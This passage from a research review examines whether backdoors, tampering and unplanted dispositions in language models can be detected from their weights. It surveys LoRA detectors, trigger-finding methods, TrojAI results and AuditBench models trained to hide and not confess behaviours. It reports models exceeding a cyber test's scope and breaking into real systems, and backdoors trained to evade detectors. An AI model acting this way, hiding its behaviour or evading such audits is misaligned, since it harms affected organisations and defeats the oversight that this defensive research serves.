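Public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of LoRAs, many with little documentation. Han and colleagues give this as a reason for developing *W2T*, which rewrites each LoRA in the standard form described in the first section and passes it to a transformer. But they trained all of their roughly 54,000 LoRAs themselves, on public image and text datasets. All have rank 8 and change only the query and value matrices. The first two collections in the table use the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the others use Llama-3.2-3B.

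| Collection | LoRAs | What each LoRA learned from | What *W2T* predicts | Result on new LoRAs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10,177 | 21 pictures of one person | 40 facial attributes | AUROC 0.896 |
| CUB | 11,788 | One picture of a bird | 312 attributes of the bird | AUROC 0.737 |
| GoEmotions | 20,000 | One short text | 28 emotions | AUROC 0.613 |
| ARC-Easy | 10,000 | The same set of science questions | Accuracy on the questions | Correlation 0.990 |

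*W2T* predicted the LoRAs' accuracy with an average error of only 0.32 percentage points. But all these LoRAs learned from the same questions and differ mainly in training settings, including a 60-fold range of learning rates and between one and four passes through the data. Accuracy probably depends a good deal on how much each LoRA trained, which the size of its update may reveal. Han and colleagues compared *W2T* with four other neural networks but not with a simple measure of update size.

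In a second test, which is more informative about transfer, the researchers took the encoder trained to predict accuracy on ARC-Easy and, without retraining it, used it to find LoRAs trained for the same task as a given LoRA. They searched a pool of 1,296 LoRAs, divided about equally among four other datasets. They scored the first ten results from 0 to 100, with more credit for correct ones near the top. A random order would score about 25. *W2T* scored 99.1 for LoRAs trained on a harder set of science questions, 88.0 for programming and 50.8 for yes-or-no questions. For school mathematics it scored 25.0, no better than a random order, while comparing the raw weights scored 33.4. An auditor with an unfamiliar LoRA would not know in advance how well the method would work on it.

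Han and colleagues also tested a change of base model, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5. The AUROC on facial attributes was 0.892, compared with 0.893 for a version trained on LoRAs for 1.5. The loss is very small, but the two base models are closely related, and the LoRA rank stayed the same.

*Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) used LoRAs that other people had made, all from one research project, *weights2weights*. That project released 64,974 rank-1 LoRAs, each of which lets an image generator depict one synthetic face. The collection is public, but its LoRAs share one training recipe and one base model, so in this respect it resembles a model zoo more than a sample of what people upload.

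The researchers tested whether one autoencoder, a network that compresses each LoRA into a code and then reconstructs it, could handle LoRAs of two ranks. No suitable rank-2 collection existed, so they trained one with the original recipe. They measured how much the generated faces changed after reconstruction, on a scale where 0 means no visible difference. An autoencoder trained only on rank-1 LoRAs scored 0.22 on that rank. One trained on both ranks scored 0.29 on rank 1 and 0.35 on rank 2. It could handle both ranks but lost some of the detail, and auditors often need fine detail.

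Their training and test sets also share some faces, because the researchers split the collection by LoRA instead of by face. The collection has 9,256 distinct faces, or about seven LoRAs per face, and the training set contains 5,734 LoRAs, or 8.8% of the collection. If every face had exactly seven LoRAs, a test LoRA would have a 1 − 0.912⁶ ≈ 42% chance of sharing its face with at least one training LoRA. Grävinghoff and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap makes their numerical scores for facial attributes optimistic. They did not test the autoencoder on other subjects, although *weights2weights* also released LoRAs for dog breeds.

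Training on more varied collections of networks seems to help. *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning* reports that including networks trained on different image datasets has a large effect on performance, for both familiar and unfamiliar data. A large collection can still cover few datasets. *WeightCLIP* (2026) uses 10,000 small image classifiers, but with 500 per dataset, they cover only about 20 datasets. It does test on datasets not used in training, though.

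The most direct way to reduce the mismatch is to train on real checkpoints. Falk, Schürholt and colleagues (2025) do this in *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs*, using models from public repositories instead of a purpose-built zoo. Their method learns a general representation of weights without labels. An auditor could train a detector on such a representation, but would still need some models with known hidden behaviours.

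### Why published scores are hard to compare

*Weight Space Learning Needs to Unify Benchmarking!* is a NeurIPS 2026 position paper by Ettling, Falk and colleagues. The criticism comes from within the field, since its authors include developers of SANE, NiNo and the original graph metanetwork.

Even on AuditBench, which is meant to be a common standard, small differences in score are reliable only within a single study, like the difference between adapters with and without blends. Boëlle and colleagues' adapter without blends answered correctly about 15% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter for the same base model, trained on the same seven categories of behaviour and without their second stage of training, levelled off at 10.0%. This gap between almost identical methods is as large as the gain from blending. A different judge, a different length of training or the choice of the best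 checkpoint could each explain it.

Studies of image classifiers often use different networks and measures. Unterthiner and colleagues scored layer statistics by R², while *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* uses Kendall's τ, so their results don't show which set of networks is harder to predict. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) compares more than a dozen methods on shared benchmarks, but these come from the small-image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. No comparison of this breadth exists for methods applied to large language models.

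*Position* (2026) similarly criticises early papers on weight generation for relying too heavily on task accuracy and being vague about how to test generalisation. It recommends comparing each method with a lookup of its nearest training example, checking for memorisation, and testing on architecture families the method has never seen. All three checks would suit auditing methods equally well.

### Which mismatches have been tested

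The table sets out the nearest available test for each mismatch, including some from earlier sections.

| Mismatch | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Han and colleagues: Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 1.5 | Very small loss, but the bases are closely related |
| Width | *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*: up to 42 times wider | Little loss in small networks with suitable training settings |
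| Rank | Boëlle and colleagues: ranks 1 to 64 | Little loss |
| All weights fine-tuned | Goel and colleagues | Good on Gemma3-4B, clearly worse on Qwen3-4B |
| Learning rate and epochs | Boëlle and colleagues | Some loss, which blending reduces |
| Training objective | Boëlle and colleagues: KTO | Poor when combined with invented documents |
| Type of data | Goel and colleagues: hidden topics to news stories | Almost complete failure |
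| Many behaviours at once | Shenoy and colleagues: 52 habits with one goal | 16 habits reported, but never the goal |
| Merging with other models | None | – |
| Quantisation | None | – |

Weight-space methods generalize best across changes in numerical settings, such as rank, and worst across changes in what the model learned. This makes auditing harder, because an auditor can often find out a model's rank but rarely knows what kind of behaviour to expect. The same difficulty arises with deliberate attacks, since detectors must also work on attacks that were absent from their training.

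No study has directly tested whether these results hold for merged or quantised models, although merging and quantisation are both routine. *WaXup* trains on merged models, but its test models each have a single behaviour, and Han and colleagues say that *W2T* does not yet handle merged adapters. Grävinghoff and colleagues added random noise to the weights of LoRAs, and most of the generated faces became badly distorted once the noise reached three quarters of the weights' normal spread. But they were testing the image generator, not whether the autoencoder still worked on the noisy weights.

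Methods that run the model may handle quantisation better than separate readers that take the weight difference as input, because a quantised model usually behaves much like the original even when rounding error swamps that difference. Researchers could check this with little effort by rounding the existing AuditBench models to four bits, or averaging them with harmless fine-tunes of the same base, and running the published readers again. They would first have to confirm that each altered model still has its hidden behaviour, since averaging could weaken it.

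## Can weights reveal tampering?

An auditor with a trusted copy of a model can easily tell whether the weights have changed, but still has to find out what the change does. Without a trusted copy, the auditor has to recognise something suspicious in a single set of weights.

### Comparing a model with a trusted copy

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one weight produces a completely different string. If a developer publishes a model's hash and a downloaded copy produces the same one, the auditor can be confident that the two files are identical. The check takes minutes for a model with 70 billion weights and needs no metanetwork. Lelle (2026) notes in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that anyone can verify a public base model this way, so an attacker who distributes a LoRA can't also alter the base unnoticed.

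A hash mismatch is less informative than a match, because converting the weights to another file format, rounding them or reordering the neurons also changes the hash. Even with a complete list of the altered weights, an auditor still wouldn't know the purpose of the changes.

A matching hash doesn't show that the trusted copy is safe, either. If somebody planted a hidden function during training, every exact copy contains it. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, review a US intelligence research programme on such hidden functions, which they call trojans. They list poisoned training data, compromised cloud platforms and insiders with legitimate access among the ways trojans can get into a model.

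### Finding the trigger in a weight difference

A learned detector is useful once an auditor knows that a model has changed and wants to know what the change does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) develops a method meant to identify a backdoor's trigger from the weight difference, without running the suspect model.

The method first runs the trusted base model on every token in the vocabulary and records the vector that reaches each of the early layers. It then multiplies each vector by the weight difference for that layer and measures the length of the result. In the first section's example, the input (1, 1, 1) produced a change of (14, 7, 14), which has length 21.

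These lengths are a poor guide on their own, because fine-tunes of the same base tend to respond to the same tokens. Between two unrelated, clean fine-tunes, the lengths had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's length σ with what is normal for that token:

z = (σ − μ)/s,

where μ and s are the token's mean and standard deviation across comparisons between clean fine-tunes. A token with length 21 is unremarkable if its mean is 20 and its standard deviation is 2, since z is only 0.5. A token with length 9 is far more suspicious if its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1, which makes z equal to 6. The method returns the word with the highest z, and it needs about six clean fine-tunes of the same base to do so.

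Khilar tested the method on models that normally correct a user's wrong answer but agree with it when a trigger phrase is present. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. The main test used trigger phrases that were not used to develop the statistic. The top word belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium.

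Khilar's method would also have missed all 100 triggers that Goel and colleagues' adapter failed to name, even though Khilar's result looks much better. Those triggers were numbers, and Khilar's method discards any candidate that isn't alphabetic and at least three characters long.

The models were also small, with at most about half a billion weights, and all had learned the same artificial task. Khilar found that restoring every examined weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. The method evidently detects a trace of the trigger in the early layers, but the backdoor can work without those changes. An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to evade it, the method failed on all eight, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

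### Telling a backdoor from a harmless habit

A word that stands out in the weight difference may have an innocent explanation. For example, a shop's customer-service model may have learned to detect the word "refund". To test for this, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a harmless control for each of their backdoors, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

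They planted behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. These included a fixed reply, a recurring topic and a negative view of one person. Their main method applies an SVD to the weight difference, as LoRAcles do, but needs no trained reader. It estimates the average effect of a small push along each direction on the model's final layer, then lists the words whose scores would rise most. In 11 of 12 settings, a word among the first ten named the hidden behaviour.

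The controls showed that two apparent successes were misleading. One variant of the method, which looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour, often ranked the trigger first or second. It ranked the trigger just as high in the harmless controls, so it was finding phrases the model had learned to detect, whether or not they activated any behaviour. The other misleading result was the refusal words that appeared for one of the backdoors. Khilar used a related safeguard, training each model on decoy phrases that led to correct answers and counting the detection of a decoy as a failure.

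The score of 11 out of 12 still overstates how well the method would work in an audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the telling words in advance, but an auditor would have to spot them among lists of unrelated words from many layers. The researchers also tested backdoors designed to avoid detection. Some evaded the methods that compare weights, others evaded the methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity, and no single method detected both kinds of backdoor. An auditor who can safely run the suspect model would benefit from using both types of method.

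### Detectors trained on clean and backdoored LoRAs

Someone who runs a public repository needs to know quickly whether each of thousands of files has been tampered with. LoRAs are convenient to check because the file is itself the weight difference. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced the first detector designed for adapters, along with PADBench, which now provides 13,300 adapters.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each LoRA to 20 numbers, five statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer. The statistics are the strength of the strongest direction, the overall size of the update, the strongest direction's share of the total strength, the entropy (how evenly the strength is spread), and the kurtosis (how common extreme entries are). They expect a backdoor to change the weights in a concentrated way,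 because it links a trigger to a response by a simple rule.

If an update has three directions with strengths 8, 1 and 1, the strongest has 80% of the total and the entropy is 0.64. With strengths 4, 3 and 3, the share is 40% and the entropy is 1.09. Logistic regression then multiplies each of the 20 statistics by a learned number, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the LoRA has a backdoor.

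The researchers trained one detector for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, on 400 clean and 100 backdoored LoRAs. Each detector then classified another 50 clean and 50 backdoored LoRAs without error. However, the test used the same two kinds of trigger as the training, and 50 clean LoRAs are too few to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of clean LoRAs would have a 22% chance of passing all 50. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

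Lelle perfectly separated 30 backdoored LoRAs from four clean ones with a single statistic, which measures how much the size of the update varies across the 196 matrices that the LoRA changes in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean value, and a fifth clean LoRA from the same population would have a one in five chance of exceeding it.

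The statistic failed on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where its AUROC was about 0.65. The average backdoor raised the statistic by about four times the normal variation between clean LoRAs in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. There, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. Recalibration wouldn't solve this, because none of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70.

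On Llama-3.2-1B, the original statistic scored 0.56, while four others perfectly separated six LoRAs into backdoored and clean. Some of these perfect scores may be luck. If three LoRAs were backdoored and three clean, a meaningless statistic would have a one in ten chance of separating them, with the backdoored ones scoring either all higher or all lower. The threshold also depends on rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean LoRA at rank 32. This is easy to fix because the rank is in the file's settings.

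The two studies found different signs of a backdoor. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests, the share of an update's strength in its strongest direction was among the better single clues, with an average AUROC between 0.75 and 0.83, while the update's overall size scored between 0.57 and 0.61. In Lelle's tests on the 1.5-billion-weight model, average size scored 0.98 and measures of concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64. Both studies included a small Qwen2.5 model, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers trained their LoRAs. These results make it less likely that all backdoors share one signature.

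Lelle also tried running the LoRAs on a fixed set of about 40 test phrases and measuring how often each phrase changed the answer. This method worked on the 7-billion-weight model without a new threshold, but it needs a test phrase similar to the trigger. For a second trigger that was unlike any of the phrases, one of the method's two measures could not separate backdoored LoRAs from clean ones, and the other was only marginally useful.

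### Attacks that were absent from training

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) used the PADBench collection to test detectors on attacks missing from the detectors' training data. Its own detector, Z-PEFT, also feeds spectral statistics to logistic regression, but calculates them separately for every attention head in every layer. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2-7B. The second and third rows are averages over four attacks, and a dash means no result was reported.

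| What was new in the test | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Single-layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the individual LoRAs | 0.999 | – | – |
| The attack, after training on one other | 0.872 | 0.815 | 0.479 |
| The attack, after training on three others | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.468 |
| The hardest attack in a more varied collection | 0.635 | – | – |
| The LoRA's rank | 0.960 to 1.000 | – | – |
| The type of adapter, in the worst case | 0.263 | – | – |

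Z-PEFT scored 0.635 on the hardest attack when its training set had no examples of that attack, and 1.000 when it did. Both training sets included a related attack on the same dataset, which evidently did little to help Z-PEFT detect the new one. A new rank was much less of a problem than a new attack, which fits the pattern in other weight-space methods.

An AUROC of 0.263 means the detector usually scored clean adapters higher than tampered ones. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.737, but an auditor without labelled examples of that adapter type wouldn't know to reverse them.

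The last column comes from Pitzalis and colleagues' retest of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' approach. Its chance-level results aren't directly comparable with the original 100% accuracy, because the retest used five statistics in total instead of 20 and PADBench contains only two of the four attention matrices. The reduced version also did poorly on familiar attacks, with an AUROC of 0.41 on one of them, so new attacks alone don't explain its failure. The full 20-statistic detector still needs a fair test on attacks outside its training set.

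*PEFTGuard* reported that its detector could recognise new attacks. The retest supports a weaker version of that claim, since an average of 0.84 is well above guessing. PEFTGuard might do better with more training, because it reads the raw updates and completed fewer than three passes through the data in the 24 hours allowed. These scores don't cover attackers who imitate clean LoRAs, a case Pitzalis and colleagues leave for future work.

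### Judging a model on its own

An auditor who has no trusted copy, or who suspects the base model itself, has no weight difference to examine. Metanetworks have detected backdoors in image classifiers and fine-tuning in small transformers without one, but only after training on many labelled models of the same kind.

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, tested this approach more widely. Teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as means, norms and singular values, and passed them to standard classifiers. Its detectors achieved an AUROC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, and 0.72 and 0.75 in the other two. The rounds covered tasks from malware detection to language processing.

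Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets, and much worse on large ones. They suggest that a large model can spread a hidden function over many small changes, each too slight to stand out. As models grew, teams did better with trigger inversion, which runs the model and works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden function.

Detectors also overfit to the models they were trained on. Many still worked on a new architecture or dataset but were very sensitive to the learning rate and the length of training. In one round on language models, four detectors had perfect scores. But when the organisers tested them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

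Reese and colleagues found that flaws in clean models, which they call natural trojans, often set off false alarms. For example, if most of the cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it much like a planted trigger. An auditor would want to know about such a flaw, but it is not evidence that anybody tampered with the model.

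### Weight Oracles

Detectors trained on known attacks may miss new ones, so Kabra and colleagues trained their detector, the Weight Oracle, without any backdoored models. It is built on the language model Qwen2.5-3B and answers questions about a network's raw weights.

The target networks are transformers with one layer and about 2,000 weights that classify four-token sequences into ten classes. The method splits each weight matrix into rows of 8 or 16 numbers. A learned layer converts each row into 2,048 numbers, the width of the language model, and adds a label identifying the row's matrix. The language model then receives the converted rows as if they were words, followed by a question.

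The researchers first checked whether a language model could compute anything from weights in this form. They trained it to multiply a matrix by a vector and pick the largest result. For about 2,000 steps its accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing, and then it jumped to about 92%.

The language model could not chain several such operations in one pass. A transformer's feed-forward layer computes a correction and adds it to its input. When the model had to reproduce this step, its accuracy stalled at 45%. The researchers found that using only the input and ignoring the correction gives 45.1%, so the model had learned a shortcut that did not use the layer's matrices. They fixed this by having the model do one matrix multiplication at a time, in five passes, while ordinary code did the steps in between. The model then predicted the outputs of unseen networks with 99.0% accuracy.

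Detecting a backdoor may not require such a complete calculation, so the researchers next trained the model to recognise anomalies. They trained it on about 4,400 networks, some normal and others with harmless defects such as dead neurons, added noise or unusually large attention weights. The model learned to answer 17 questions, such as whether a network had dead neurons or an unusually strong pathway through its attention layer. To screen a new network, the researchers put 13 of these questions to the model and combine the answers into one suspicion score.

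In a test on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, all with the same type of attack, the detector's AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs. It can catch 94% of the backdoored networks if the auditor accepts false alarms on 20% of the clean ones. This is notable because the detector was not trained on any backdoors, although one of the harmless defects in its training data was quite similar, in that a single token dominated the network's decision.

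A second test mixed four types of attack, and the overall AUROC fell to 0.81. The table gives the AUROC for each type. Type A is the attack used in the first test.

| Attack type | Total size of the weights | Best hand-made statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| B | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| C | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| D | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-made statistic targets the attention layer, where traces of type A appear, and it detects that type slightly better than the oracle does. On types C and D it is no better than guessing, while the oracle still does moderately well. An auditor who can't predict the attack should therefore prefer the oracle. These differences are uncertain, though, because each type had only about 12 backdoored networks if the mixed test also used 50 in total. Results for type A also vary between tests. Kabra and colleagues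 report 0.752 for their best attention statistic in the first test, far below the 0.927 in the second.

It isn't clear how much the language model contributes. A simple classifier that used only the activity of the language model's early layers reached 0.88 in the single-attack test, compared with 0.93 for the whole model. Starting from the version that had learned to simulate networks lowered the mixed score from 0.81 to 0.73. This suggests the oracle mostly recognises unusual statistics rather than working out what the network would do. Kabra and colleagues did not test whether a smaller detector trained on the same defects would do as well.

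### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models and 1% have a backdoor. If the oracle performed as well on them as in its single-attack test, it would flag 94 of the 100 backdoored models and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real would be

94 / (94 + 1,980) ≈ 4.5%.

An auditor who rejected every flagged model would therefore reject about 21 clean ones for each backdoored one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. The perfect scores above don't rule out that a LoRA detector would wrongly flag 3% of clean files. At that rate, only about a quarter of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every backdoor.

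Such a detector could still help an auditor decide which models to examine first. The oracle would clear 7,926 of the 10,000 models, only six of them backdoored, and the auditor could spend more time on the other 2,074. But these figures assume that attackers keep using the attack the oracle detects best. An attacker who can test attacks against the same detector before releasing a model will choose an attack it misses, so a clean result would be much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor.

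### What theory rules out

Cryptographic theory shows that no efficient search can trigger some backdoors. Testing a model's behaviour, however thoroughly, therefore can't guarantee that it has none.

A backdoor may be visible in the weights even if its trigger can't be found. An auditor might recognise a structure that doesn't belong in a language model and reject the model without finding the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) treats detection by querying a model separately from detection by reading its weights. Its most general result is designed to hide a backdoor only from people who query the model.

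Khilar reviews several stronger proofs that, for certain kinds of network, a backdoor can stay hidden even from an auditor who has every weight. No weight-reading method can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor, however large its training set. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, whereas most attacks in this field fine-tune a model on poisoned examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that fine-tuning is more limited, because a model can only pick up a trigger rule that is learnable from examples, and an auditor with the weights could in principle reconstruct such a rule. Khilar's 14 successes on ordinary backdoors fit this argument, but the failures against an informed attacker suggest that what is possible in principle may still be far from a working detector.

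Hash comparison still works, because it detects a change without having to recognise what the change does. A trusted copy of the model, made as early as possible, is therefore worth keeping, along with records of who trained the model and on what data. Reese and colleagues recommend combining such provenance checks with input filtering and continued monitoring after release, because they don't consider any single safeguard sufficient.

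## Can weights reveal dispositions that nobody planted?

A trusted copy doesn't help when the original has the problem. Ordinary training can give a model bad tendencies that its developer neither wanted nor noticed. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. As far as anyone knows, nobody planted this behaviour. An auditor would like to find such a tendency in the weights before the model does harm.

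### Dispositions, backdoors and facts

A disposition can be thought of as a pattern of probabilities across situations. Suppose a model endorses a user's wrong answer 4% of the time at first, 15% after the user objects once, 45% after two objections and 80% after three. This model is sycophantic only under pressure. A tester who never objects will see almost no sycophancy, so the model looks rather like a backdoored one. But its probability of giving in rises gradually with each objection, however the user words it. With an ordinary backdoor, the probability would stay at 4% until a particular phrase appeared and then jump.

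Dispositions are harder to distinguish from backdoors when the trigger is a kind of content. The AuditBench models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers could count as having either a narrow disposition or a backdoor. An auditor doesn't need to settle this. The number of situations that bring out the behaviour matters more, because it determines how easily ordinary testing will find it.

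The same behaviour can be planted in one model and arise unintentionally in another. Two models could flatter users equally often, one because its developer wanted flattery and the other because the people who rated its replies liked being flattered. The weights don't record anybody's intentions, but the origin may still affect how easy the behaviour is to find. A planted behaviour often comes from one dataset with one purpose, which could concentrate the change in the weights.

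A model can learn facts about a behaviour, and be able to state them, without having the disposition to behave that way. Some AuditBench models learned from documents that describe their supposed behaviour, but in an independent screening several of the Qwen models rarely showed it.

How often a disposition appears depends heavily on the situations examined. After four other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for more. The search found the same four and nothing else as serious (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). That is a rate of less than one in 100 million, compared with one in five in the British test. In most of the transcripts, the model presumably had no chance to do anything similar.

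### The argument for auditing frontier models this way

The case for finding natural dispositions in the weights of a frontier model can be set out as follows.

Premise 1: The model's weights fix its dispositions.

Premise 2: An auditor can recover a trace of a disposition from the weights at a feasible cost.

Premise 3: The labelled examples that researchers use to develop and check their methods resemble natural dispositions.

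Premise 4: The methods stay reliable on frontier models.

Conclusion: An auditor can use weights to find out which dispositions a frontier model has.

Premise 3 matters even for methods that need no training examples, because researchers still have to measure how often those methods are right.

### Do the weights fix the disposition?

In one sense, premise 1 is trivially true, since the weights and architecture fix the probability of every reply to every input. But the input can supply a disposition that the weights lack. For example, in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of every input) to tell Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes text and images, that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The prompted model has a fixation with owls, but the difference between its weights and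 the original's is zero.

The researchers then had this "teacher" write 100,000 sequences of numbers, and used LoRA to train a fresh copy of the model, the "student", on the numbers alone. The student picked up some of the teacher's fixation, although none of its training data mentioned owls. This effect is called subliminal learning. One of their measures was how far a model's internal representations of unrelated images shift towards the trait. Depending on the type of trait, the students' average shift ranged from about an eighth to about half of their teachers'. The student's fixation is in its weights, so an auditor could hope to find it there.

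AI companies also deploy their models with system prompts, tools and saved notes, so an audit of the weights covers the model but not the whole product. During long reasoning, a model might work out a harmful plan for the task at hand even though no stage of its training favoured such plans. The weights make that reasoning possible, but they may contain no separate tendency towards such plans for an auditor to find.

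Premise 1 therefore holds only in a limited form. The weights determine how the model responds in each situation, but the auditor still has to decide which situations matter.

### Strong directions in three open models

Labelled examples of natural dispositions are scarce, so methods that need no trained reader are attractive. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) presents one called WeightWatch. In each layer, it applies an SVD to the weight difference in the two matrices through which attention and the feed-forward layer write to the residual stream, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives 32 × 2 × 20 = 1,280 directions.

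While the model runs, the method measures how closely its internal vector for each token lines up with every direction, and keeps a record of the highest and lowest values. An input that sets a new record in any direction raises an alarm. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about

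2t/n,

which for 1,280 directions is 2.6% after 100,000 inputs and 0.26% after a million.

In eight of nine kinds of backdoored model, the alarm caught between 93% and 100% of replies to triggered prompts, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it caught 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan think this is because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary inputs and had already widened the normal range. A common disposition would also widen that range. If a model flatters users in everyday conversations, flattery counts as normal and doesn't set off the alarm.

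For open-ended auditing, Zhong and Raghunathan ran three widely used open models on the same million conversations. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations that lined up with it most and the ten that lined up least, and had the language model GPT-5.1 summarise them in at most ten words. The table shows how many directions had a summary containing certain keywords.

| Keyword | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
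|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Mathematics or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Step | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these profiles match how the models behave. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, a habit that Zhong and Raghunathan believe nobody had documented. Qwen and Llama, which have more directions about steps than OLMo, used the word "first" in at least 70% of their answers to 30 competition mathematics problems, compared with 30% for OLMo.

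The number of directions found for a behaviour is at best a rough guide to how often a model shows it. OLMo used emoji in 26% of its replies and Llama in only 6%, although OLMo had one emoji direction and Llama had two. Because OLMo's training data are public, Zhong and Raghunathan could also compare its directions with the data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples they checked but produced no directions, while Midjourney content made up about 0.1% and produced three. They suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but an auditor who found no political directions could not tell whether the training had no effect or the method had missed it.

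The method also finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations. It could detect that a model is sycophantic under pressure only if some of the million users objected repeatedly and their conversations were among the 20 most extreme for some direction. Even then, a summary like "user insists on wrong answer" wouldn't reveal whether training had taught the model to give in or to stand firm.

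Cost is not a serious obstacle. If the conversations average 1,000 tokens, running a 70-billion-weight model on a million of them takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. At the GPU speed and price used earlier to estimate training costs, that is about 100 GPU-hours, or $200.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

In another method, SVD rank truncation, researchers use the weight difference to change the model and then ask the altered model about itself. The method's developers noticed that most of the weight changes in an AuditBench model they examined have one dominant direction. They measured this by stable rank, the sum of the squared strengths of a change's directions divided by the largest squared strength. Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give (64 + 1 + 1)/64 ≈ 1.03, and strengths of 4, 3 and 3 give 34/16 ≈ 2.1. Most of the changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

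The developers guessed that the strongest direction holds the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones hold the later training against confessing. Keeping only the strongest direction might then restore a model that has the behaviour and will admit to it. They tried this on all 56 models, asked each altered model 15 general questions about unusual habits, and had GPT-5 make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour from the replies. For one model that praises only Anthropic researchers, the unaltered version gave a bland answer about hedging too much, while the altered version said it might be overly agreeable with people who have certain professional affiliations.

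One of the ten guesses was right 85% to 98% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but 18% to 38% of the time on models that had learned it from chat transcripts. The second rate is no better than the roughly 40% that ordinary questioning achieves on such models. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Truncation seems mostly to restore a description that the documents had taught the model to give. The developers point out that nobody has verified their explanation of what each direction holds.

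A brief further test used the model with 52 habits and one hidden goal, which was to get a high score from the reward model. With one direction left, GPT-5 identified none of the habits. With two or three directions left, it identified three habits, and with three directions it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. This suspicion is encouraging because the introspection adapter never reported the goal, but it comes from a single model.

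### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

An auditor who already has a particular trait in mind can construct a direction for it. The first step is to fine-tune one copy of a model on replies that show the trait and another on replies that show its opposite. Writing θ₊ and θ₋ for the two sets of weights, the trait direction is

w = θ₊ − θ₋.

Suppose the first fine-tune changes three weights by (3, 1, 2) and the second changes them by (−1, 1, 2). The last two changes are the same in both, perhaps because both sets of replies have the same format, so they cancel and leave w = (4, 0, 0). The auditor then computes the cosine similarity between w and the weight difference of another fine-tuned model. The similarity is 8/(4 × 3) ≈ 0.67 for a difference of (2, 1, 2) and 0 for a difference of (0, 3, 4).

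The method's developers tested it on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. They built a direction for "evil" behaviour and compared it with fine-tunes on such data and on harmless control data. With a few exceptions, similarity to this direction separated the two groups, and the test required no examples of the models misbehaving. This may be the best evidence so far that weights can reveal a disposition nobody planted, because the narrow data doesn't directly teach the broader misbehaviour.

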